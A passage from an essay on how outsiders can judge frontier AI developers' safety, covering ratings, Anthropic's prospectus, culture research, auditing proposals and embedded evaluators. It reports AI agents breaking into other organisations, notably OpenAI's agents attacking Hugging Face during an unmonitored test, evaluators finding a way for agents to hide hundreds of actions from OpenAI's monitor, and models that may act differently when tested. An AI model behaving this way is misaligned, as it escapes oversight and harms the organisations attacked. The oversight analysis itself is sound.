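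The rating has other weaknesses. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that then came third. The researchers disclosed this and published their reasons for every score, so readers can check the scoring. Anthropic's score is also out of date because it applies to a framework the company replaced in February 2026.

Outsiders may learn more from changes to a framework than from its score. A draft of xAI's framework set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and xAI left the thresholds out of the final framework in August. It gave no clear reason. The timing suggests that the thresholds had become inconvenient, though xAI may have concluded that they were badly chosen. Google DeepMind also made its framework vaguer. One version gave a doubling of the pace of AI progress as an example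 of a dangerous acceleration, and the next gave no figure.

The most useful missing item is a *risk tolerance*, the largest risk a company is willing to accept, stated as a probability and a severity. Every company scored below 25% for defining one. If a developer published its tolerance along with its own estimate of each model's risk, outsiders could start to tell a perception gap from an externality gap. An estimate far below those of informed outsiders would suggest a perception gap, while a realistic estimate with a tolerance that would shock the public would suggest an externality gap. Outsiders can't make either comparison if a company uses only words such as "severe" and "acceptable."

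### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published a broader rating, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in July. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 headings, ranging from benchmark results to military contracts and the treatment of whistleblowers. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew, and the institute averaged the grades.

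| Developer | Framework score, Stelling and colleagues | Score for governance in the framework | Overall grade, Future of Life Institute | Grade for governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | C+ (2.66) | B |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | C (2.28) | C |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | C (2.01) | C− |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | D+ (1.32) | D+ |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | F (0.65) | F |

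The two ratings rank these five developers in the same order, except that Google DeepMind and Meta swap places. This agreement is only limited evidence that the order is right, because the index's section on frameworks uses SaferAI's criteria and evidence, so both ratings could contain the same mistakes.

The letter grades also suggest more precision than the method can support. A C+ starts at 2.3, and OpenAI missed it by 0.02 of a point. Slightly higher marks from one reviewer could have closed that gap. The index gives OpenAI a C+ in one passage and a C in its tables. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the C.

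Outsiders can't see how individual experts graded, and each expert decided how much weight to give each piece of evidence. Companies get credit under two of the 37 headings for answering the Future of Life Institute's own survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A careful company might reasonably decline to do either, and only five of the nine answered the survey. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify most company claims and that its method may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to document.

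The index is more useful where it compares a company's policy with its record. Reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had whistleblowing records that didn't match their policies. Meta's written policy was reasonable, but the company was enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticising it. Reviewers disagreed about companies with neither a policy nor any known complaints, such as DeepSeek and Mistral. Some thought there was little to grade, and others gave weight to the absence of reported retaliation. That absence is weak evidence, because employees who fear retaliation also keep quiet.

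The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, about five weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It had just named OpenAI the leader in risk assessment for its broad tests and use of outside testers. The reviewers' comments were more informative than the grade, which did not convey their warning that developers were neglecting the risks of using models internally. The reviewers also told OpenAI to assess those risks before broad internal use instead of afterwards.

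The index also has a heading for serious incidents, but it can count only publicly known ones, so it missed Gemini's break-ins in May, which Google didn't report until September.

### A prospectus written under threat of lawsuits

Companies face few penalties for a misleading answer to a survey, but American investors can sue over a materially false or misleading statement in a prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic's prospectus is therefore a rare case of a frontier developer describing its risks when mistakes could be expensive.

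Even with the threat of a lawsuit, some parts of an IPO filing are more informative than others. A company can get into trouble for leaving out a risk but rarely for including one too many, so lawyers include nearly everything. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reported that risk factors took up 80 of the 261 pages in Anthropic's September draft. They took up more than 90 pages in the public version of 26 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. A company that was careless about safety might have produced a similar list if it had good lawyers.

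Statements of purpose are also weak evidence. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports 42 uses of "Company Purpose" in Anthropic's filing, which also includes a warning that Anthropic may not achieve that purpose. thezvi noticed that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, which leaves out who might cause it.

Specific statements about the business are more valuable, because investors rely on them and can check some of them later. One example is the disclosure that Anthropic had delayed training a model by more than a month. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that Anthropic also told investors in the draft that it needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive, and acknowledged that safety research competes with model development for computing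 power, money and skilled researchers.

Business Today's *‘Resist shutdown, conceal info’* reports that the draft also expresses a belief that the market will reward reliable and secure AI, but describes the returns on Anthropic's safety investments as unclear. Someone who thinks safety is already profitable could quote the first statement, and a critic could quote the second. The second probably deserves more weight because it is more surprising for a company to tell potential investors, whereas the first is an opinion about the future that investors would find hard to challenge in court.

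Outsiders can also use the filing to estimate what a delay would cost. The amended version put Anthropic's commitments for purchases and leases at about $895 billion, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months, The Tech Portal reports. That is about $1.3 billion a week, and Anthropic would owe most of it whether or not it was training a new model. The company had nearly twice the amount due in those 12 months in cash and short-term investments, even before it sold shares. The filing can't show what Anthropic would lose to a rival during a delay.

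The biggest omission from Anthropic's prospectus is how much the company spends on safety. In a September blog post, Anthropic reported that 6% of its research computing went to safety in one sample week, and gave a share of 12% for research driven by AI itself. Neither figure gives an amount in dollars or shows whether the share is rising. If the prospectus had included an annual total, investors could have held the company to it and compared it with the next year's. Anthropic has a reasonable excuse, because the industry has no agreed definition of safety spending and a company could inflate the total by counting ordinary product work. But Anthropic could have given its own definition and kept to it.

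A prospectus also has to cover what could reduce the value of investors' shares, which is not what most outsiders need to know. Harm to everyone else matters only if it leads to lawsuits, lost customers or new laws. Trevor Noren of the research firm Sage Road told the Los Angeles Times that the question for investors is whether misbehaving models would stop the company from growing. A well-written prospectus could therefore help to reveal the firm's own interest but would give outsiders almost no information about the size of the externality gap.

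On the day the shares began trading, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident in its systems and wouldn't give in to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. That went further than the prospectus. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic said in it that most of the slowdown Amodei wanted would have to cover the whole industry, and that the company would lose to its rivals unless it succeeded in using AI to build better AI. The delays Anthropic announced later that month fit the promise better than they fit the prospectus, but the promise lets Anthropic decide how much time is necessary.

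### Whether outside measures predict anything

A rating is useful if companies with better scores later have fewer accidents, or at least behave better. Researchers have tested similar measures in other industries.

Nuclear power is the closest industry to frontier AI in the size of the accidents people fear. In *Exploring the Relationship Between Safety Culture and Safety Performance in U.S. Nuclear Power Operations* (2014), Morrow, Koves and Barnes compared survey answers from nearly 3,000 employees at 63 American sites with records of each site's performance, such as unplanned reactor shutdowns and the regulator's findings. Sites with better survey results tended to do better on several of these measures, though not all, both at the time and in the following year. The relationships were modest.

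With 63 sites, chance could plausibly explain any correlation weaker than about 0.25, so the study could easily have missed weaker effects. It also couldn't show that culture caused the good performance. None of the sites had a meltdown, the disaster that matters most, so the survey predicted only lesser troubles. The nuclear industry's own safety body had access to the staff, whereas outsiders have no comparable survey of AI developers.

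Employees write about their employers in public, and they evidently know things about a company that its accounts don't reveal. Campbell and Shang (2022), in *Tone at the Bottom*, searched Glassdoor reviews of American companies for language associated with corporate misconduct, which they measured by recorded violations of the law. The wording of the reviews improved predictions of misconduct even after they controlled for a company's size, industry and past violations. It also helped to predict later complaints by whistleblowers.

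The method would be harder to apply to frontier developers. Campbell and Shang could learn from violations at many companies, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, and much of what worries people about them is legal. The records also omit violations that regulators never discovered. Reviews can also mislead when a company controls what people say, as OpenAI did with its exit agreements.

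Tom Reader and Alex Gillespie, psychologists at the London School of Economics, and their colleagues reviewed research on public evidence of organisational culture in *Unobtrusive Indicators of Culture for Organizations* (2020). This evidence includes customers' complaints, executives' statements and online reviews, which researchers can collect without the company's permission. It partly avoids a weakness of surveys, which can be least accurate at the organisations with the worst cultures because employees who fear their managers may not answer honestly.

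Reader and Gillespie tested one of these traces in *Stakeholders in Safety* (2021), a study of British hospitals. Patients' written complaints about unsafe care helped identify hospitals with higher death rates than expected, and were more helpful than the hospitals' own staff surveys and incident reports. Complaints and deaths could both be higher at a hospital for reasons the study didn't measure. Patients also usually know when something has gone wrong, whereas a chatbot's users may not. But people outside an organisation sometimes notice danger before its staff do. For example, Hugging Face discovered that it was under attack before OpenAI realised whose agents were responsible.

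Neither of the AI ratings includes such a test. Stelling and colleagues leave for later research whether strong commitments go with strong practices. The Future of Life Institute tracks how grades change over time but doesn't compare them with later accidents.

By the end of September 2026, the top four companies in the July index (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google) had all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations. This comparison is discouraging but crude, and it doesn't show that good grades cause break-ins. These companies have some of the most capable agents and run huge numbers of tests, and Anthropic found its cases only by searching its records. A developer that ran fewer tests, or never looked, would have less to disclose.

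A fair test would have to account for how much each developer uses its agents. Suppose one developer runs its agents a million times and has 10 break-ins, while another runs them 10,000 times and has one. The first has 10 times as many break-ins but one-tenth the rate per run. Outsiders can't make that adjustment unless companies publish how much they use their agents and how thoroughly they search for problems.

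With only nine companies, even perfect records would have to show a correlation stronger than about 0.67 between grades and accidents before chance became an unlikely explanation. The correlation between a work group's safety climate and its injuries, one of the best-established results in this field, has a strength of only 0.39. An index that predicted accidents equally well would therefore probably fail the test. Researchers could learn more by tracking many small failures, such as unauthorised internet access during tests, at each company over several years than by waiting for a few large ones.

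### Learning to pass

Companies respond to ratings, which is partly why raters publish them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) listed ways for each company to raise its future scores with "relatively modest effort". It recommended that Anthropic publish a full whistleblowing policy, as OpenAI had done, and Anthropic had published one by the 2026 edition. The institute's advice may not have been the reason, but if it was, it gave employees rules they could cite to a manager.

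Outsiders can infer less from a company's whistleblowing policy once publishing one earns a better grade. Suppose that, before anyone grades these policies, 60% of careful developers and 20% of indifferent ones publish one. An outsider who thinks a developer is 50% likely to be careful should raise that estimate to 75% on seeing a policy. Once a good grade depends on having one, perhaps 95% of careful developers and 85% of indifferent ones publish a policy, and the outsider should raise the estimate only to 53%. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control.

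Documents are especially easy to improve. Three of the index's four governance headings concern whistleblowing, and two of those three assess the policy and how openly the company shares it. Only the third assesses how the company has treated people. Stelling and colleagues suggest improvements for every company on every criterion. This helps sincere companies find their gaps, but a company that only wants a better score can also use the suggestions to find the easiest marks. Stelling and colleagues recognise that public ratings may encourage companies to make promises mainly for their reputation.

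An AI model that recognises tests could earn its developer a high grade and then behave differently in use. In its draft prospectus, Anthropic calls models' possible awareness of being tested a "significant limitation" on judging their safety.

Raters could give more weight to acts that are hard to fake, such as giving up a launch or keeping a critic in a senior job. They could also change some of their criteria without notice, so that companies couldn't prepare for them. But then nobody could tell whether a lower grade meant that a company had become less careful or that the test had become harder, and companies could fairly complain that they didn't know what standard they had to meet.

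## What access inside the company adds

Public evidence mostly shows what a developer did. To learn why, outsiders need to find out what its leaders knew and expected when they decided, and who disagreed. That information is in messages, minutes and people's memories, and outsiders need either the company's permission or a legal power to get it. Two inquiries in other industries indicate how much they can learn with that access.

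### BP and Boeing

After the Texas City refinery explosion in March 2005, the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, urged BP to commission an independent panel on safety culture at its five American refineries. BP agreed and paid for it. The panel, led by James Baker, had no legal power to compel cooperation, but BP gave it access to sites, staff and documents. The panel and its consultants interviewed more than 700 people, from refinery workers to senior executives, surveyed thousands more, and examined how each refinery managed the risk of fires, explosions and toxic leaks.

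The panel reported in January 2007 that the injury figures BP had found reassuring mainly reflected everyday accidents such as falls. BP had also sometimes failed to fix hazards that its own audits and inspections had found. The interviews and survey showed that staff at the Cherry Point refinery trusted their managers and spoke openly, while staff at Texas City, Toledo and Whiting did not. Injury figures couldn't show this difference, and BP's position in the market can't easily explain it, because BP owned all four refineries.

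The panel said it lacked the information to conclude whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety to cut costs. The Chemical Safety Board, which can issue subpoenas, finished its own investigation of the accident two months later. It concluded that cost-cutting and production pressure from BP's executives had weakened safety at Texas City.

After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, Congress passed a law in 2020 requiring the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to convene experts to review safety culture at manufacturers whose own employees do some certification work on the FAA's behalf. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents, considered seven surveys and interviewed more than 250 people. In February 2024 it reported a disconnect between senior managers and other staff on safety culture. Many employees doubted that they could report problems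 without reprisals. Boeing had tried to protect the engineers who did the FAA's work by reorganising their unit, but the panel found that managers could still punish them through pay and furlough rankings.

Both panels therefore found strong evidence of a gap between what senior people believed about their company and what staff experienced. But identifying the gap didn't close it. In 2009 the federal workplace safety regulator proposed a fine of $87 million against BP, then a record, largely for hazards the company had failed to correct at Texas City. The next year 11 people died when the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded while drilling a well for BP. The Baker panel had looked only at refineries, so nobody can fairly blame it for missing problems in BP's drilling business, but the case shows how much the scope an inquiry is given limits what it can find.

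### Auditing a company as well as its models

The Baker and Boeing panels both followed disasters. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues proposed making outside review of frontier developers routine. They argued against relying on a company's own tests because its staff may not foresee every danger, and because a company that wants to launch a model has an incentive to find it safe. An auditor can correct the first problem just by telling the company what it missed. Correcting the second requires someone to act on the findings, and Brundage and colleagues accept that auditing works only alongside safety standards that companies have strong reasons to meet.

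They define four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how much an auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor can judge | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Largely information that the company supplies | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best existing practice; recommended for all frontier AI |
| 2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements | Risks across the company as well | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
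| 3 | Fewer assumptions still, with more direct checking | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | The same range, with the most confidence | Not yet feasible |

For the higher levels, auditors would need to interview staff and examine the inside of models, training processes, governance records and records of how the company divides its computing power. They would get more of this access as the level rose.

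Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company because a model that looks safe in isolation can still be dangerous in the way its developer uses it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test that the company's monitors didn't cover. An auditor who examined only the company's released products would have had no reason to notice this gap, but one who examined the whole company could have asked for a list of every place where agents ran and checked which were monitored.

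Auditors would periodically do a thorough review of slow-changing matters such as governance and safety culture, and automatic checks would run between reviews. A serious incident or a new release would prompt an extra review. Because a developer can change a model within days of an audit, auditors would list the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse when those assumptions stopped being true.

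Several people who worked on the proposal come from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI models and would probably get more work if it succeeded. The proposal would also constrain these organizations by requiring auditors to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving to or from a developer, and by letting a separate body withdraw their accreditation.

### What developers have let evaluators see

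In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude, and described its work on them as informal pilots or research collaborations under confidentiality agreements. Little had changed by June 2026, when METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what it published about GPT-5.6 Sol. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that outside evaluators often got limited access to models, limited information and little time.

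The Hugging Face attack changed what access developers were willing to offer. In September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors who work inside the company with nearly the same access as an employee, and Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. The table compares the terms of four reviews that began between July and November.

| Review | People and time | Main limits on access | Control over publication |
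|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research on the Hugging Face attack | Three people, six days | Seven agreed questions; OpenAI's own inquiry was out of scope | OpenAI could redact non-public information, apart from the general terms of the work |
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring | Two people, three weeks | OpenAI staff accompanied them; they used its devices and met some technical staff | A broad summary only; they couldn't independently disclose redactions |
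| METR at Anthropic | Six people, announced in October | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Anthropic can redact narrow categories but can't veto findings; METR can dispute redactions in public |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Agreed models, periods and questions; staff whom OpenAI has approved | Apollo reaches its own conclusions; OpenAI can redact the evidence, but not just because it is unfavourable |

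Wijk and colleagues were due to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, but the company invited them back twice when they needed more data. Their investigation was meant to cover 26 June to 13 July, though nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later. They reported that, apart from the redactions they noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing that mattered to their conclusions. But they could not check OpenAI's account of its own response, so they could not explain why nobody stopped the agents in June, which is the question that bears on OpenAI's leaders.

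In their review of the monitoring OpenAI was relying on, METR and Redwood found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report and said it had patched the flaws that affected its live safeguards, though the evaluators hadn't verified the repairs. A METR researcher had spent three weeks on a similar exercise at Anthropic and also found several new vulnerabilities, according to the March 2026 entry in METR's *Updates*. Staff at both companies had evidently missed weaknesses in their own safeguards, so both companies stood to gain from letting outsiders look.

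METR's arrangement at Anthropic is the closest so far to what Amodei promised. The six evaluators have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks. Anthropic compared the arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is a little generous to Anthropic because, unlike a bank, it can ask its examiners to leave.

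Anthropic plans three tiers of access for evaluators, with METR alone in the highest. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier, where evaluators do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

### What METR learned about Anthropic's speed

METR's most revealing inside review so far examined how fast Anthropic was improving its models. The review began in August, before the embedding agreement and separately from it, and METR published the result on 5 November. METR estimated that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though METR was very unsure of that figure.

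Outsiders with only public models could not have made this estimate as well. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 times, and METR got a higher one of 1.9 on the company's own index because it could include models that Anthropic hadn't released. METR also saw informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system, in which employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR gave these polls very little weight, since people had answered quickly and a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do. Access to internal opinion is still useful, because a leader who relied on the polls could have badly misjudged the company's speed.

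Ajeya Cotra of METR then compared the findings with Anthropic's safety framework. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes her view that the company already seemed to have crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Perhaps the most practical thing an evaluator inside a company can do is hold it to its own written standard, using evidence the public doesn't have.

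The public has to take much of this on trust. METR said Anthropic had removed most of the evidence it had found most useful for its conclusions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that this made the report harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would help other developers go faster too. That argument is reasonable, and withholding the causes also protects Anthropic's business. Readers of the redacted report can't tell how much each reason influenced the decision.

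McCandlish also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. If so, Anthropic's leaders had little perception gap about their speed, and they kept that speed for other reasons. But he wrote this after reading METR's report. An estimate he had recorded before METR started would be better evidence.

### OpenAI's narrower version

Apollo was one of four assessors that signed agreements with OpenAI on 16 November. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire studies the inner workings of models. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this resembles contract work, though he welcomes all four projects.

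The assessors' access falls well short of the employee-like access Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's Slack (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, called the promise "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to people it hasn't already approved.

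Apollo's terms limit what it can publish about motives at OpenAI. It can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also means that if an employee says "we raised this and they overruled us", Apollo can't publish that until OpenAI confirms it or Apollo finds a document that does. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

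As thezvi points out, none of the four initial projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Transluce may come closer to checking this in early 2027, when it and OpenAI plan to run an eight-week study that examines, among other things, how test results inform decisions to release a model.

### Records that would show what leaders believed

Most of this work is about models, so an assessor who wanted to know whether leaders see safety as serving their interests would ask for different documents.

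| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Release decisions, with the reasons given at the time | Whether leaders considered harm to outsiders or only losses to the company |
| Objections that leaders overruled | Whether warnings arrived, and whether anyone answered them |
| Criteria for bonuses and promotion | Whether the people deciding gain more from speed than from caution |
| Board papers | Whether directors heard what staff had reported |
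| Forecasts made before the outcome was known | Whether leaders' estimates of risk were too low |

Pay criteria are probably the easiest to interpret. The Baker panel recommended that a significant share of refinery managers' pay depend on meeting goals for preventing major accidents. If an AI developer paid a bonus for launching on time and nothing for finding a fault, that would suggest an agency gap regardless of what anyone said about safety.

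Forecasts are the best way to tell whether a leader misjudges the danger or knowingly accepts it. Suppose that before each of 20 releases, a developer's leaders and its safety staff separately estimate the chance of a serious incident within six months. The leaders say 2% each time and the staff say 15%. Four of the releases then lead to incidents. If the releases were independent, the chance of four or more doing so would have been about 0.06% at the leaders' figure and 35% at the staff's. The leaders had a perception gap, and people in their own company could have corrected it.

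Now suppose the leaders had also written 15% and released all 20 models anyway. They would have understood the risk, so better information would be the wrong remedy, and an assessor would look at pay and at who bore the losses. From outside, the two companies would have the same record of launches and accidents.

The method works only for incidents common enough to count, which excludes catastrophes. Leaders who are good at predicting small failures might still be wrong about large ones.

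No published agreement clearly gives an evaluator all of these records. An evaluator with access like that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams should learn a good deal about release decisions, but probably wouldn't see board papers or executives' pay. Excluding legally privileged information could matter more than excluding model architecture, because if leaders ever discussed in writing how much of the damage from an accident the company would have to pay for, they may well have been asking a lawyer.

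### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes

METR handles payment better than most auditors do. It is funded by donations, has not accepted funding from AI companies and refuses gifts from frontier developers' employees. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It does accept free use of the companies' models, worth roughly $400,000 in the Hugging Face investigation alone. Anthropic's conditions for its evaluators also restrict financial ties. For example, evaluators should not hold its shares or take its funding, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*.

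An evaluator that takes no money can still depend on developers for access. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from letting outsiders investigate in future, and that this had affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, although they stood by their conclusions. In the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one reader argued that no other industry would call such a report independent. That seems too harsh, since the investigators disclosed the pressures on them, but readers can't know how the report would have differed without those pressures.

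*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that measured what happens when companies choose and pay their auditors. The factories studied had to commission yearly pollution audits. Under the normal system, auditors reported that about 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was about 59%. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors by lot, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of the readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that broke the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

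In its June framework, Anthropic asked for a similar system, but it would be harder to run for AI. Two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model is safe, whereas anyone with the right instrument can remeasure smoke. There are also so few competent evaluators that choosing among them by lottery wouldn't add much independence. Random assignment would at least stop a developer from dropping an evaluator it found difficult.

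The most useful idea about publication in *Frontier AI Auditing* is to send the full report to directors and, in some cases, regulators, and to give the public a redacted version. This would protect trade secrets while letting someone other than the chief executive see the evidence. It would also make overruling a warning riskier for executives, because directors could no longer say they hadn't known.

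So far, the law requires little access inside the company. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for evaluators but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, doesn't specify what that means. The White House accord calls for outside auditors but is voluntary. Illinois will require audits from 2028. Until then, American developers mostly decide for themselves whom to admit and what to show them.

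Lawsuits are the main exception. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging 80 incidents of "loss of control" and a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. California still has to prove this, but if the case goes forward, the state's lawyers can demand internal messages and question executives under oath, which no embedded evaluator can do. But they will be looking for evidence of fault, and OpenAI's lawyers for evidence against it, so neither side has much reason to ask whether leaders were honestly mistaken.

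### Whether records can reveal a motive

Sociologist Diane Vaughan's work on the Challenger launch is the best reason to think that internal documents and interviews can sometimes show why leaders acted as they did. Such evidence overturned her first suspicion of NASA's managers. For years, the managers had explained their reasoning to each other in paperwork they had no reason to think a researcher would read. Vaughan also had the evidence that the Rogers Commission had gathered.

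Self-deception is harder to find this way. A leader who believes what suits them will sincerely write down a low estimate of risk, as an honestly mistaken leader would. An assessor could instead compare how the leader treats good and bad news. Suppose a test catches a fault 80% of the time, so a faulty model passes 20% of the time. If leaders accept every pass but order a second test after every failure, and release the model if it passes the second time, a faulty model gets through 36% of the time. Each retest might look sensible on its own, but a pattern of retesting only unwelcome results would show that leaders had set a higher standard for bad news, even if they hadn't noticed.

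People also write differently when they know evaluators can read their messages. Executives may settle difficult questions by phone or copy in a lawyer. Interviews can recover some of what the documents leave out, so it matters whether employees can speak to an assessor in private. The day before Anthropic announced its agreement, METR proposed that developers allow this. At OpenAI, if an employee approaches Apollo without prior approval, Apollo must tell the company before the two can have a substantive conversation.
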